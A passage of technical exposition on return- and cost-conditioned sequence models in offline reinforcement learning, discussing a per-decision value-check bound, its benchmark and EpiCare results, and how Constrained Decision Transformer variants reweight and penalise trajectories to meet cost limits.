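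$$|g_t - Q^*(a)| \le \rho + 2\epsilon, \qquad \rho = \min_i |g_t - Q^*(a_i)|.$$

Suppose the target is 50 and three candidate actions have true values of 40, 48 and 55, so $\rho = 2$. If estimates can be off by up to $\epsilon = 4$, the actions with values 48 and 55 might be estimated at 44 and 51. The rule would then pick the action with value 55 and miss the target by 5, which is within the bound of 10. More candidates can reduce $\rho$ but not $\epsilon$. If the target is above the value of every action the model generates, more candidates may not reduce $\rho$ much either.

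The bound applies to a single decision, and Pei and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee an episode's return. The true value also assumes good play afterwards, which is odd for a policy asked for a middling score. In the ten-step game that pays up to 10 points per step, every first move still allows a total of 90 to 100. If the request is 50, the move with the closest value is the one that earns nothing. Given a free choice of moves, the rule would waste five steps and then play perfectly. The total would be exactly 50, but a beginner would face an opponent that suddenly switches from earning nothing to perfect play. In practice, the candidates come from a model that was asked for about 50, which should rule out such extremes. Still, matching the total doesn't determine how the policy spreads it over the episode, and Q-ALIGN DT's cheetah also sometimes delayed part of the requested return.

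On the three medium locomotion datasets, the average absolute error was 12.9 with the value check and 22.6 without it. Most of the improvement was on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On Hopper, the error fell from 12.9 to 10.4, which is within the spread between seeds. With only two candidates per step, the method behaved much like an ordinary return-conditioned policy. The check adds little time because the network processes all candidates together. A decision takes 0.013 seconds, compared with 0.010 for the Decision Transformer.

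Pei and colleagues tested the method with target returns above and below the dataset maximum in the experiment with removed trajectories described earlier, but they report the results only as curves, without error figures.

The method was also tested on EpiCare, a simulation of treating patients over time, with targets of 0.4 and 0.8 times the dataset maximum, both well within the data. Compared with behaviour cloning, the lower target raised the clinical return by 22% and cut adverse events by 52%, while the higher target raised the return by 65% and cut adverse events by 40%. The Decision Transformer hardly responded to the change in target. With this method, a user can trade benefit against risk by changing a single number, but can't set a limit on the risk.

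### Requesting a return and a cost limit together

To set the risk directly, the user needs a second target. In offline safe reinforcement learning each step also has a cost, such as a collision, and the total must stay below a limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer adds a cost-to-go to its input and subtracts each cost from it, just as it subtracts rewards from the return. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what happens when a user requests a return $g$ and a cost $c$ together. The ideal policy has the familiar form

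$$\pi(a \mid s, g, c) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g, c \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g, c \mid s)},$$

and the probability that matters is now that of getting both numbers in the same trajectory.

Suppose half of a delivery robot's recorded trips had a return of 80 and a cost of 30, because it drove fast, and the other half had a return of 40 and a cost of 5. A return of 80 and a cost of 5 are each common, but no trip had both, so conditioning on that pair means dividing zero by zero, however large the dataset. In general, if a tenth of the trajectories have the requested return and a tenth have the requested cost, the share with both can be anything from zero to a tenth. It is 1% if the two are independent. For a high return and a low cost, it is less than 1% if high returns tend to come with high costs, which is when users most want that combination.

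The coverage theorem for returns still holds, up to a constant factor, when the return's probability is replaced by the joint probability $\alpha_F$. When $\alpha_F$ drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound on the return's shortfall grows by a factor of 8.5. The same bound applies to the requested cost minus the expected cost. As stated, it limits how far the expected cost can fall below the request, but safety depends on how far the cost can rise above it. This distinction doesn't matter in a fully deterministic environment, because the ideal policy achieves any supported pair of return and cost exactly.

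Matching a target cost is also different from staying under a limit. The user wants a cost of at most 10, but the model learned to produce a cost of 10. If it has incurred only 2 by the middle of the episode, the remaining target of 8 corresponds to recorded play that went on to incur 8 more.

Bai and colleagues therefore change the training in three ways. They extend return-coverage rebalancing to costs by giving each trajectory $\tau$, with return $R(\tau)$ and cost $C(\tau)$, the weight

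$$W_\tau = \exp\left(\alpha R(\tau)\right) \cdot \text{sigmoid}\left(\gamma\,(c_{\text{lim}} - C(\tau))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants, and the sigmoid is near 1 for costs well below the reference $c_{\text{lim}}$ and near 0 for costs well above it. They add a term that rewards actions with high estimated value. And they subtract the estimated future cost, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that adjusts itself:

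$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + b\,(\hat J_c - \kappa)\right).$$

Here $\hat J_c$ is the policy's current estimated cost, $\kappa$ is a reference level and $b$ is the step size. The penalty grows while the estimated cost exceeds $\kappa$ and shrinks afterwards. Since $\kappa$ is only a reference for training, the user can request different cost limits later.

These changes favour safe, high-return behaviour in general, but they don't supply the missing pairs. Reweighting can't create them, and the value and cost terms apply only to actions the model predicts for recorded pairs. Unlike Q-ALIGN DT, the method never shifts its targets during training, so its response to an unsupported pair still depends on how the network generalises. Bai and colleagues report better trade-offs than earlier methods on the DSRL benchmark, where they ran one trained policy at several cost limits.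 That result concerns changes to the cost limit, so it isn't evidence about requested returns above the dataset maximum.
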